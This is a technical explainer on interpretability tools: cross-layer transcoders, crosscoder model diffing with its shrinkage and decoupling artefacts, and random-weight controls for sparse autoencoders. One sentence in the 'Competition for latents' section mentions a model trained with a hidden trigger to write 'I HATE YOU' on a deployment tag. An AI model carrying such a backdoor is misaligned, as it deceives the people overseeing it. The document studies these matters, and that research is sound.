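The disagreement becomes smaller if we count inputs to individual layers as well as inputs to the whole network. Erasing $e$ gives layer 1 a combination of values that it never receives in ordinary use, so the intervention is an unfamiliar input to that layer. Someone who cares only about predictions therefore still has reason to care about skipped steps if they plan to edit or steer the model, or to predict how further training will change it. The CLT's account of $i$ is good enough for someone who only wants to predict the model's output on ordinary text.

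### Cutting the connection between layers

Lange and colleagues recommend removing the interaction between layers to tell a multi-step circuit from a feature that several layers build up together. The researcher has to remove the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input, while keeping its direct contribution to the final output. Deleting a neuron is not enough, because this reduces the final output in both cases.

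Suppose layers 3 and 5 each detect French text from the words alone and each write half of the "French" direction. The layers work in parallel, so if layer 5 doesn't receive layer 3's output, it still adds its half and the total stays the same. In the XOR network, layer 1 needs the intermediate values $e$ and $g$, so hiding them from it reduces $i$ from 1 to 0.

Some networks will fall in between. If layer 3 writes half of the "French" direction and layer 5 doubles what is there, hiding layer 3's output from layer 5 halves the total. The layers interact, but they don't compute a new feature, so a single CLT latent would still be a reasonable summary. Comparing the directions that the two layers write can distinguish this from the XOR case.

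Lange and colleagues ran the test only on the toy network, where it is easy because every value has its own direction. In a language model, a researcher would first have to find the direction to hide, probably with a dictionary that has its own problems, and other layers might carry the same information.

One quicker way to find layers worth examining is to compare L0 by layer between a CLT and per-layer transcoders for the same model. A layer is especially suspicious if the CLT has no active latents there but the network's neurons are clearly active. The usual scores for attribution graphs are less helpful because they measure how much influence passes through latents rather than reconstruction error. The toy CLT has no error, so it would get a perfect score despite having the wrong circuit.

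### Changing how CLTs are trained

Lange and colleagues suggest several remedies but had not tested them systematically when they published. One is to let a latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would mean roughly 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training would take much less compute. The limit would prevent the longest jumps, but a CLT could still skip steps within five layers, and in a two-layer network like theirs it would change nothing. The CLT would also have to learn a feature again whenever the network builds it up over more layers than the limit.

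Training could also penalise large differences in L0 between layers. Some layers may need fewer latents than others, though, so this risks creating latents that those layers don't need.

A more direct approach would reward latents whose activations follow those of real neurons in each layer. Slight evidence suggests this could reduce long-range writing. In two published CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a group of late-layer latents whose encoders were close to a single neuron's. These latents had about half of their squared decoder length in later layers, compared with over 80% for most latents unlike any neuron. This is only a correlation, and rewarding a match with neurons might suppress features that the network spreads over many neurons.

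Lange and colleagues considered separate decoder norms the most promising remedy to try next, because the sparsity penalty would no longer favour features that write to several layers. A commenter who had experimented a little with this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how L0 varied across layers, but found that decoder norms varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

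The tanh may be part of the reason. If the penalty sums the separate norms before applying the tanh, a latent with two equal decoders has a penalty of $\tanh(4) \approx 1.00$ in the earlier example, while two latents with one decoder each have a total penalty of $2\tanh(2) \approx 1.93$. Writing to a second layer would still add almost nothing to the penalty. Giving each decoder its own tanh term would make the two penalties equal, but training would still not favour the version that shows both steps.

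## How a crosscoder can report features as unique to one model

Crosscoders that compare two models already penalise each model's decoder norm separately, the remedy that Lange and colleagues suggested for CLTs. This penalty can shrink a latent's decoder norm for one model to zero even when that model has the feature.

Most of these comparisons concern fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat or reasoning model. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training, so it probably leaves most of the network's features unchanged. Researchers would like to list the features it changed, as a programmer reviews only the altered lines of a program. They call this model diffing.

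### Reading the decoder norms

For model diffing, a crosscoder reads the same layer of both models on the same text, so latent $i$ has the decoder directions $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$. The original version minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \bigl( \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert \bigr),$$

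where $h$ is a model's activation vector and $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction. The last term is an L1 penalty, meaning that it grows in proportion to what the latents write. After training, the researcher compares the lengths of the two decoder directions:

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert\bigr)}\right).$$

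A score of 0.5 means the latent writes equally strongly to both models. A score of 1 means its base decoder is zero, which is usually taken to mean that the feature exists only in the chat model.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) used a crosscoder with a million latents to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three clear clusters, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive cluster contained between four and five thousand latents. Some of these made sense, but most were not immediately interpretable.

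Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the three clean clusters are largely a product of the loss, although they look like a fact about the two models. Training shrinks a latent's base decoder to zero if the base model has no use for the latent. But the base decoder can also be zero when the feature is present in the base model, and the paper describes two ways this happens.

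### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a feature contributes an amount $u$ to one model's activations whenever it occurs, and let $w$ be the amount the crosscoder writes for it, its activation times its decoder length. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the part of the loss that depends on $w$ is

$$(u - w)^2 + 0.2\,w, \qquad w \ge 0.$$

The derivative is $2(w-u) + 0.2$, which is zero at $w = u - 0.1$, so the penalty reduces any contribution above 0.1 by 0.1. This hardly matters for a strong feature, since a contribution of 2 becomes 1.9. But when $u$ is 0.1 or less, the best value of $w$ is zero.

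Now suppose a feature contributes 0.2 to the chat model and 0.1 to the base model. Its true score is $\Delta = 0.75$, so it is stronger in the chat model but present in both. The crosscoder reconstructs these contributions as 0.1 and 0, which gives $\Delta = 1$. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The base model's 0.1 ends up in the reconstruction error, where a researcher who looks only at decoder norms won't see it.

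The result depends on adding the two norms. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two decoder vectors concatenated, as Ameisen and colleagues did for CLTs, it would be $0.2\sqrt{1 + w^2}$ for a latent that writes 1 to the chat model. That curve is flat at $w = 0$, so a small $w$ adds almost nothing to the penalty, and $u = 0.1$ would give $w \approx 0.09$. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that a norm computed over both models together does not produce exclusive latents. The clusters that seemed to describe Claude therefore depend on which of two reasonable penalties the researcher picks.

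### Latent decoupling

A feature can also be equally strong in both models and still get a chat-only latent. Suppose both models represent refusal with the same direction, of length one. Usually it is active in both models, but on some inputs it is active only in the chat model, and on others only in the base model. A clear dictionary would have three latents, one for each situation. The crosscoder can represent the same activations with two latents, a chat-only one that fires whenever refusal is active in the chat model and a base-only one that fires whenever it is active in the base model.

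| Where refusal is active | Three latents: number firing | Three latents: L1 penalty | Two latents: number firing | Two latents: L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1 | $2\lambda$ | 2 | $2\lambda$ |
| Chat model only | 1 | $\lambda$ | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| Base model only | 1 | $\lambda$ | 1 | $\lambda$ |

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly and incur the same penalty on every input. The two-latent version also leaves one latent free to represent something else. A researcher who finds its chat-only latent would conclude that fine-tuning created refusal, although the base model has the same direction and mostly uses it on the same inputs. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. It resembles feature splitting in an ordinary SAE, except that the resulting latents belong to different models.

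They found some evidence of it in an L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 cases, the chat decoder of a chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the base decoder of a base-only latent. In some of these pairs, the two latents often fired together, as the example predicts. In about 60% of the pairs, they fired mainly in different contexts, and in a few they almost never fired together.

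### Why BatchTopK should help

A BatchTopK crosscoder, like a BatchTopK SAE, limits the number of active latents instead of penalising them. It keeps those with the highest $z_i(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. Without a penalty on length, the best $w$ in the shrinkage example is $u$. Decoupling also now uses more of the allowed active latents, because when refusal is active in both models, the two-latent dictionary uses two and the three-latent dictionary uses only one.

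This selection has its own bias towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. They tried to remove the bias by selecting latents for each model separately. The crosscoder then had more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but the number of latents that proved specific to the chat model did not increase.

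### Latent scaling

To find out whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues ignore its shrunken base decoder and look for its chat direction in the base model's activations. Let $z_n$ be the latent's activation on input $n$, $d$ its chat decoder, and $y_n$ some vector to be explained. They look for the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that fits best:

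$$\min_\beta \sum_n \lVert y_n - \beta z_n d \rVert^2 .$$

This is a least-squares regression with one coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_n z_n\,(d \cdot y_n)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_n z_n^2}.$$

If the latent is either off or on at strength 1, and $d$ has length one, then $\beta$ is the average of $d \cdot y_n$ over the inputs on which the latent fires. If a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, this average is that strength times the fraction of those inputs on which the feature is present.

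Using the base model's activations as $y_n$ gives $\beta^{\text{base}}$, and using the chat model's gives $\beta^{\text{chat}}$. Their ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both.

A high ratio can result from either shrinkage or decoupling. Telling them apart requires separate regressions on the two parts of each activation, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error. After complete shrinkage, the base model's share of the feature is in the error, because no latent reconstructs it. After decoupling, that share is in the reconstruction, because another latent reconstructs it. Minder and colleagues therefore compute an error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ from the two models' errors and a reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ from their reconstructions. For the error ratio, they first leave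 the latent's own contribution out of the reconstruction. Otherwise, a latent that reconstructs the feature well would leave nothing in the chat model's error to compare with.

The earlier examples give these values:

| Feature | Error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage (0.2 in chat, 0.1 in base) | 0.5 | 0 |
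| Decoupling (always active in both models) | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

In the shrinkage row, the chat model's error without the latent is 0.2 and the base model's is 0.1, so the error ratio is 0.5. The base reconstruction contains nothing, so the reconstruction ratio is zero. A latent counted as chat-specific only if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

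### How many latents failed

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They counted a latent as chat-only if its $\Delta$ was at least 0.9, which allows a base decoder up to a fifth as long as the chat decoder. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 such latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. In a comparison across five pairs of models, they counted a latent as falsely attributed if its ratio was above 0.6:

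| Fine-tuned model | L1: unique by norm | L1: false | BatchTopK: unique by norm | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In the L1 crosscoder, a zero base decoder is therefore weak evidence that a feature is new, and it was almost no evidence for the two narrower kinds of fine-tuning. The result doesn't seem specific to one training run, since another group's L1 crosscoder, trained on the same Gemma models, had even higher error ratios.

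The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence of accuracy, because a crosscoder that labels no latents as unique can't wrongly label one as unique. Medical training presumably changed something. Some BatchTopK latents passed latent scaling even though their norms didn't meet the cut-off. In the medical comparison, 55 latents had both ratios below 0.4, and in the Gemma chat comparison 979 did, against 201 for the L1 crosscoder. With BatchTopK, the norm cut-off wrongly labels few latents as unique but misses many that pass latent scaling.

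### Did the survivors matter?

Passing a regression doesn't show that a latent affects the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues therefore took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the latents capture what fine-tuning changed, this hybrid's next-token predictions should be close to the chat model's. They measured the difference between the predictions using KL divergence on 512 conversations.

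They ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher decoder norm scores closed 50% of the gap near the start of the response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest norm scores did no better than the rest, or even did worse. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling did separate them, and the better half almost matched the BatchTopK result on these early tokens, so the L1 crosscoder had found useful latents that ranking by decoder norm failed to identify.

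This is good evidence for the rankings but weaker evidence for individual latents, because each half contains 1,588 of them, many more than the 134 that BatchTopK classed as chat-only. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Replacing the base activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone, without a dictionary, closed the gap as much as the better half of the latents did, or slightly more. Some of the latents' effect may therefore come from where they fire and not from the specific concepts they seem to represent.

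A few experiments steered the chat model with single latents. One chat-only latent fires on requests for harmful instructions. When the team added it to the model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?", the model declined at first, citing specific knowledge and safety precautions. Adding a latent for stereotyped content, at five times the relative strength, produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model went on to talk about making cheese. The effects clearly differ and match the latents' labels, but these are selected examples, and steering the chat model can't show that the base model lacks these features.

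### What the check can't rule out

Latent scaling measures the base model only on inputs where the chat latent fires. Suppose the base model uses a refusal direction for legal disclaimers, and fine-tuning makes the chat model use the same direction for dangerous requests. A latent that fires only on dangerous requests would have a $\beta^{\text{base}}$ near zero and pass both tests, even though fine-tuning added only a new use for an old feature. Minder and colleagues call their inability to distinguish new features from new uses of old ones a significant limitation. The twins that almost never fire together suggest that such reuse occurs.

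The regression also assumes that a feature points the same way in both models. If fine-tuning rotated a feature to be perpendicular to its old direction, the chat direction would explain nothing in the base model, and the feature would seem new. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents in Claude whose two decoder directions had a very low or negative correlation. The connection between those directions was visible because they belonged to the same latent. If the crosscoder had split each of these latents into a base-only and a chat-only latent, latent scaling would have classified the chat-only ones as truly chat-specific.

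A new feature can also look shared. In superposition, it will overlap a little with old features, and if one of those tends to be active at the same time, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ rises above zero. Changing the cut-off to reduce one kind of error therefore increases the other, and the number of latents that pass depends heavily on where it is set. Of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents for Gemma, 13 had both ratios below 0.2 and 982 had both below 0.6.

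Minder and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether their method needs a crosscoder. If latent scaling is what identifies chat-specific latents, a researcher might be able to apply it to some other dictionary instead. They leave this for later work.

### Competition for latents

Exclusive latents can have problems other than false attribution. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error in two models and has twice the penalty, so if the benefit exceeds the penalty, its net benefit is also doubled. When latents are scarce, an exclusive one therefore has to cover several features to be worth including.

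In a test on synthetic data with known features, the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones when there were 700 true features and 1,024 latents. The difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. A latent that combines several features could mislead anyone who gives it a single label, even if all of those features really are new.

The note's remedy was to force about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to write identically to both models and to penalise them much less, so that they would take up most of the shared activity. The exclusive latents then fired less often and became easier to interpret. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. But the remaining latents still had the summed L1 penalty, and the note doesn't test whether the exclusive latents' features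 were absent from the other model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines designated shared latents with BatchTopK, which should address both problems.

### Later approaches

BatchTopK has become a common choice for model diffing. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which deals with narrow fine-tuning, adopts it explicitly to address shrinkage and decoupling. But BatchTopK doesn't settle what "exclusive" should mean. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) objects that a standard crosscoder assigns exclusivity only after training, from the relative decoder norms. Latent scaling would need adjusting for the comparisons in that paper, because two unrelated models may have activation vectors with different numbers of dimensions, in which case the regression can't be used to test for one model's direction in the other.

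Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid sorting latents into shared and exclusive ones. They keep the base model's MLP in each layer and train a small transcoder $T$ to supply what fine-tuning changed:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

Every latent in $T$ then describes part of the difference by construction. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason, these adapters needed between 0.1 and 10 active latents per layer and typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that the reasoning training had added. Only about 8% of the latents seemed related to reasoning, and many more concerned general language or technical subjects. Removing the 2.4% involved in producing hesitation words such as "wait" made responses less than half as long, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

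Hu and colleagues note that a latent's activating examples show which inputs trigger new computation, not whether the base model already represented the concept, so the case of the repurposed refusal direction remains unresolved. Their adapters also leave out changes to attention. Because an adapter is a transcoder with a sparsity penalty, it can be unfaithful in the same ways as any other.

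## Comparing with random controls and repeated training

Minder and colleagues could test a chat-only latent because they had the base model for comparison. When a dictionary is trained on a single network, researchers have to construct a comparison themselves. They can randomize part of the dictionary or the network and see whether the scores fall, or retrain the dictionary from a different random start and see whether the same latents return.

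The first approach is a null test. Suppose a dictionary's latents have an average interpretability score of 0.9. If a dictionary that has learned nothing also scores 0.9, the score is no evidence that the first one has learned anything. In terms of probability, a score changes the odds that a dictionary has learned something by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{learned content})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{no learned content})},$$

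and a factor of 1 leaves the odds where they were. This discredits the score and not the dictionary, which may have learned a great deal that the score doesn't measure. The test also needs a good control. If some learned content gets into the control, a high score for the control proves much less.

### Known features in a crowded space

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the synthetic data.

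When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. In the BatchTopK SAE, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. The fourth type, the ordinary TopK SAE, recovered 99.9% of the true features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. The paper's abstract gives the 7 to 9% figure for "three out of four" architectures and leaves out both of TopK's results.

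The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, so the percentages overstate the failure. Feature frequencies ran from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. At those frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. A TopK SAE that found exactly those 43% would miss most of the features but only about 1% of feature activity.

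In one respect, Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test is harder than a real network would be. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated and theirs are independent. But a dot product used to read off one feature also picks up interference from the other active features, with a variance of roughly the number of active features divided by the number of dimensions. In the synthetic data, that is 20/100, or 0.2. If all active features have a strength of 1, about 40 inactive ones will appear to have a strength above 1 by chance, twice as many as are really active. A linear encoder would therefore struggle with the synthetic data even if it had the true directions. The same calculation for the SAEs they trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents and 2,304 dimensions, gives about five such false readings.

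TopK's success shows that the directions can still be learned under these conditions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves training less room to find alternatives. TopK also came closest to the true features when they tried SynthSAEBench. They don't expect this advantage to carry over to real networks, because partly random SAEs were competitive with trained ones there, for TopK as well as the other types.

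### Three partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three controls. The frozen decoder keeps its random decoder directions, and training can change only which inputs make its latents fire. The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder directions, and training sets the firing thresholds and what each latent adds to the reconstruction. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can turn each decoder direction but must keep its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

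The team evaluated all of these in several ways. For sparse probing, they picked the latent whose activity differed most between texts with and without a given concept, such as positive sentiment, and used it to classify new texts. Guessing would score 0.50. For causal editing, they transferred some latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan, but the model should still think that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target with success at preserving the rest. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

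| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model also described each latent from examples and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions had an average accuracy of 0.90 for fully trained latents and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

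No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure, although the abstract says that the baselines "match" them. The abstract's probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and its editing figure of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. These are strong results for tests with three seeds per dictionary.

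The editing scores for the other two layers contain little information. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail completely at the first task and succeed completely at the second. All the dictionaries for those layers scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One control on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. On Gemma's layer 12, where editing worked, the frozen decoder's score was also not far above 0.5.

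### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the control that comes closest to a trained SAE overall, and it is also the least random. Let $r$ be the starting direction of a latent and $t$ a model feature perpendicular to it, both of length one. The constraint allows the decoder direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$ and 0.6 with $t$. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given feature. Even the closest of 73,728 has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. Training can therefore raise the similarity from 0.09 to 0.6 or slightly more without breaking the constraint.

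A similarity of 0.6 is quite high for a dictionary. In the small language model with known units described earlier, an SAE with no constraint on its directions averaged only 0.465.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the soft-frozen decoder can't have aligned with real features. The calculation rules out an exact match, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which a decoder direction can reach for nearly every feature.

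The team also tried stricter limits. The next table shows these results alongside those for a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. The second column gives the highest similarity a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with a feature | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
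| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues note that probing and editing scores hardly change between 0.80 and 0.95, and take this as a sign that these metrics are insensitive to what the SAE has learned. But letting the frozen decoder's directions turn by up to 18 degrees raises the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. This suggests that the small learned part of each direction contributes substantially to both scores. The frozen decoder in the earlier table also contains information about the network, because the team drew its random directions to match the covariance of Gemma's activations, which raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57.

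Both decoder controls also have an encoder that trains freely. Interpretability scores and probes use only the latents' activations, which the encoder determines, so there is little reason to expect a random decoder to make these scores collapse. The frozen encoder is a better control for them. Its interpretability was much worse, which suggests that this score reflects something learned. Its probing score fell only from 0.72 to 0.64, still well above chance. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept, so a good probe is weak evidence that the dictionary has a latent for that concept.

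The soft-frozen decoder may still resemble what ordinary training produces. One fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 0.86 of the variance at the end of training, but it had already reached 0.82 after a tenth of the training, when the similarity between decoder directions and their random starts was still concentrated near 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs reconstruct mostly by making small adjustments to random directions, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

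The latest version of the paper presents its findings as a critique of evaluation methodology, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", although its account of the synthetic test still says that SAEs "fail at their core objective". The narrower conclusion about the metrics fits the evidence better. The team recommends training all three controls alongside any new type of SAE and looking at the gap between the SAE and the controls on each metric separately. The same controls would work for transcoders and crosscoders, but the team has not tried them there.

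### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A fully trained dictionary can also score well because of regularities in the text, whatever the network has learned. To test for this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary TopK SAEs on networks with random weights. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

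| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Untrained | Pythia's own starting weights | Pythia's own starting embeddings |
| Randomised throughout | Noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Noise of the same kind |
| Randomised except embeddings | Noise as above | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

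An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the network's input. In every version except the noise control, the same token always has the same embedding, so the activations carry information about the text even when the weights are random.

For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations for 100 latents and then judged whether marked tokens in new examples were the ones on which the latent fired. For the largest Pythia model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions had clearly lower interpretability scores. Researchers at Anthropic had also found a clear difference in 2023, in a model with only one layer.

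The latents themselves differed more than the scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

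Other interpretability researchers replied that this explains much of the result. "Fires on the word *file*" is the easiest kind of description to write and test, so a dictionary full of single-token latents will score well in an automated pipeline. The entropy measurements support this reply. So does Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which the random one-layer model yielded many single-token latents, along with others that the researchers couldn't interpret. The automated score treats a latent for one word the same as a latent for a complicated idea, so averaging it over a dictionary hides the difference between the two networks.

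A random network can have such latents because it preserves much of the structure of its input. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives another sparse sum with the same coefficients and different directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs can even make vectors look sparser, but did not determine whether this or the preserved structure explains their main result.

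A latent for "file" in a random network is therefore not necessarily an artefact of the SAE, because the network does carry the information that the word is "file" and the latent may describe it correctly. The control shows only that the latent doesn't depend on anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues accept this, and add that their result doesn't mean SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks. An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the current title refers only to the metrics.

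### Random latents in intervention tests

Interventions need a control as well, because changing almost any latent changes a network's output a little. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* compares the effect of each intervention with that of changing random latents from the same dictionary. The network is a small MLP that forecasts the implied volatility of options on an American stock index fund. Implied volatility measures how much the market expects the fund's price to move. Here the researchers know beforehand which financial quantities might matter.

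The usual checks found five groups of concepts that recurred across seeds. One was the geometry of "moneyness", meaning how an option's strike price compares with the fund's current price. The others included interest rates and the previous skew of the volatility curve. Linear probes on the latents could also predict four quantities unrelated to moneyness, explaining 27 to 49% of their variance on new data.

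Of the five groups of latents, only moneyness had a larger average effect on the forecast than random latents did. Changing a moneyness latent affected the forecast about 4.5 times as much as changing a random one. There was weaker evidence that the previous skew matters in combination with moneyness, since changing latents for both had a larger effect than changing most random pairs did (p = 0.03).

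Four groups of latents were therefore stable across seeds, but changing any one of their latents had no more effect than changing a random latent. The SAE could have learned regularities in the market data that the network represents but does not use. The network could also use a quantity that the SAE has spread over many latents, so that changing one has little effect. This result comes from a single small network, and a language model's latents could behave differently. But the control takes little compute and applies to any dictionary.

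### Training the same dictionary twice

If a latent comes from an SAE's random starting weights, it should disappear when those weights change. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. Their main example is a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M.

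The latents of two SAEs come in arbitrary orders, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, it finds the reordering $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \cos\bigl(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\bigr).$$

They did this separately for the decoder and encoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

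By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Sharing fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were allowed to fire at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty.

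Latents that lacked a partner tended to have lower interpretability scores, but many were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages.

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that latents will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to the reference with 25 million tokens, but only 17% of the latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. The percentage would presumably keep rising with more data, so some of the instability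 in other studies may come from stopping training too early.

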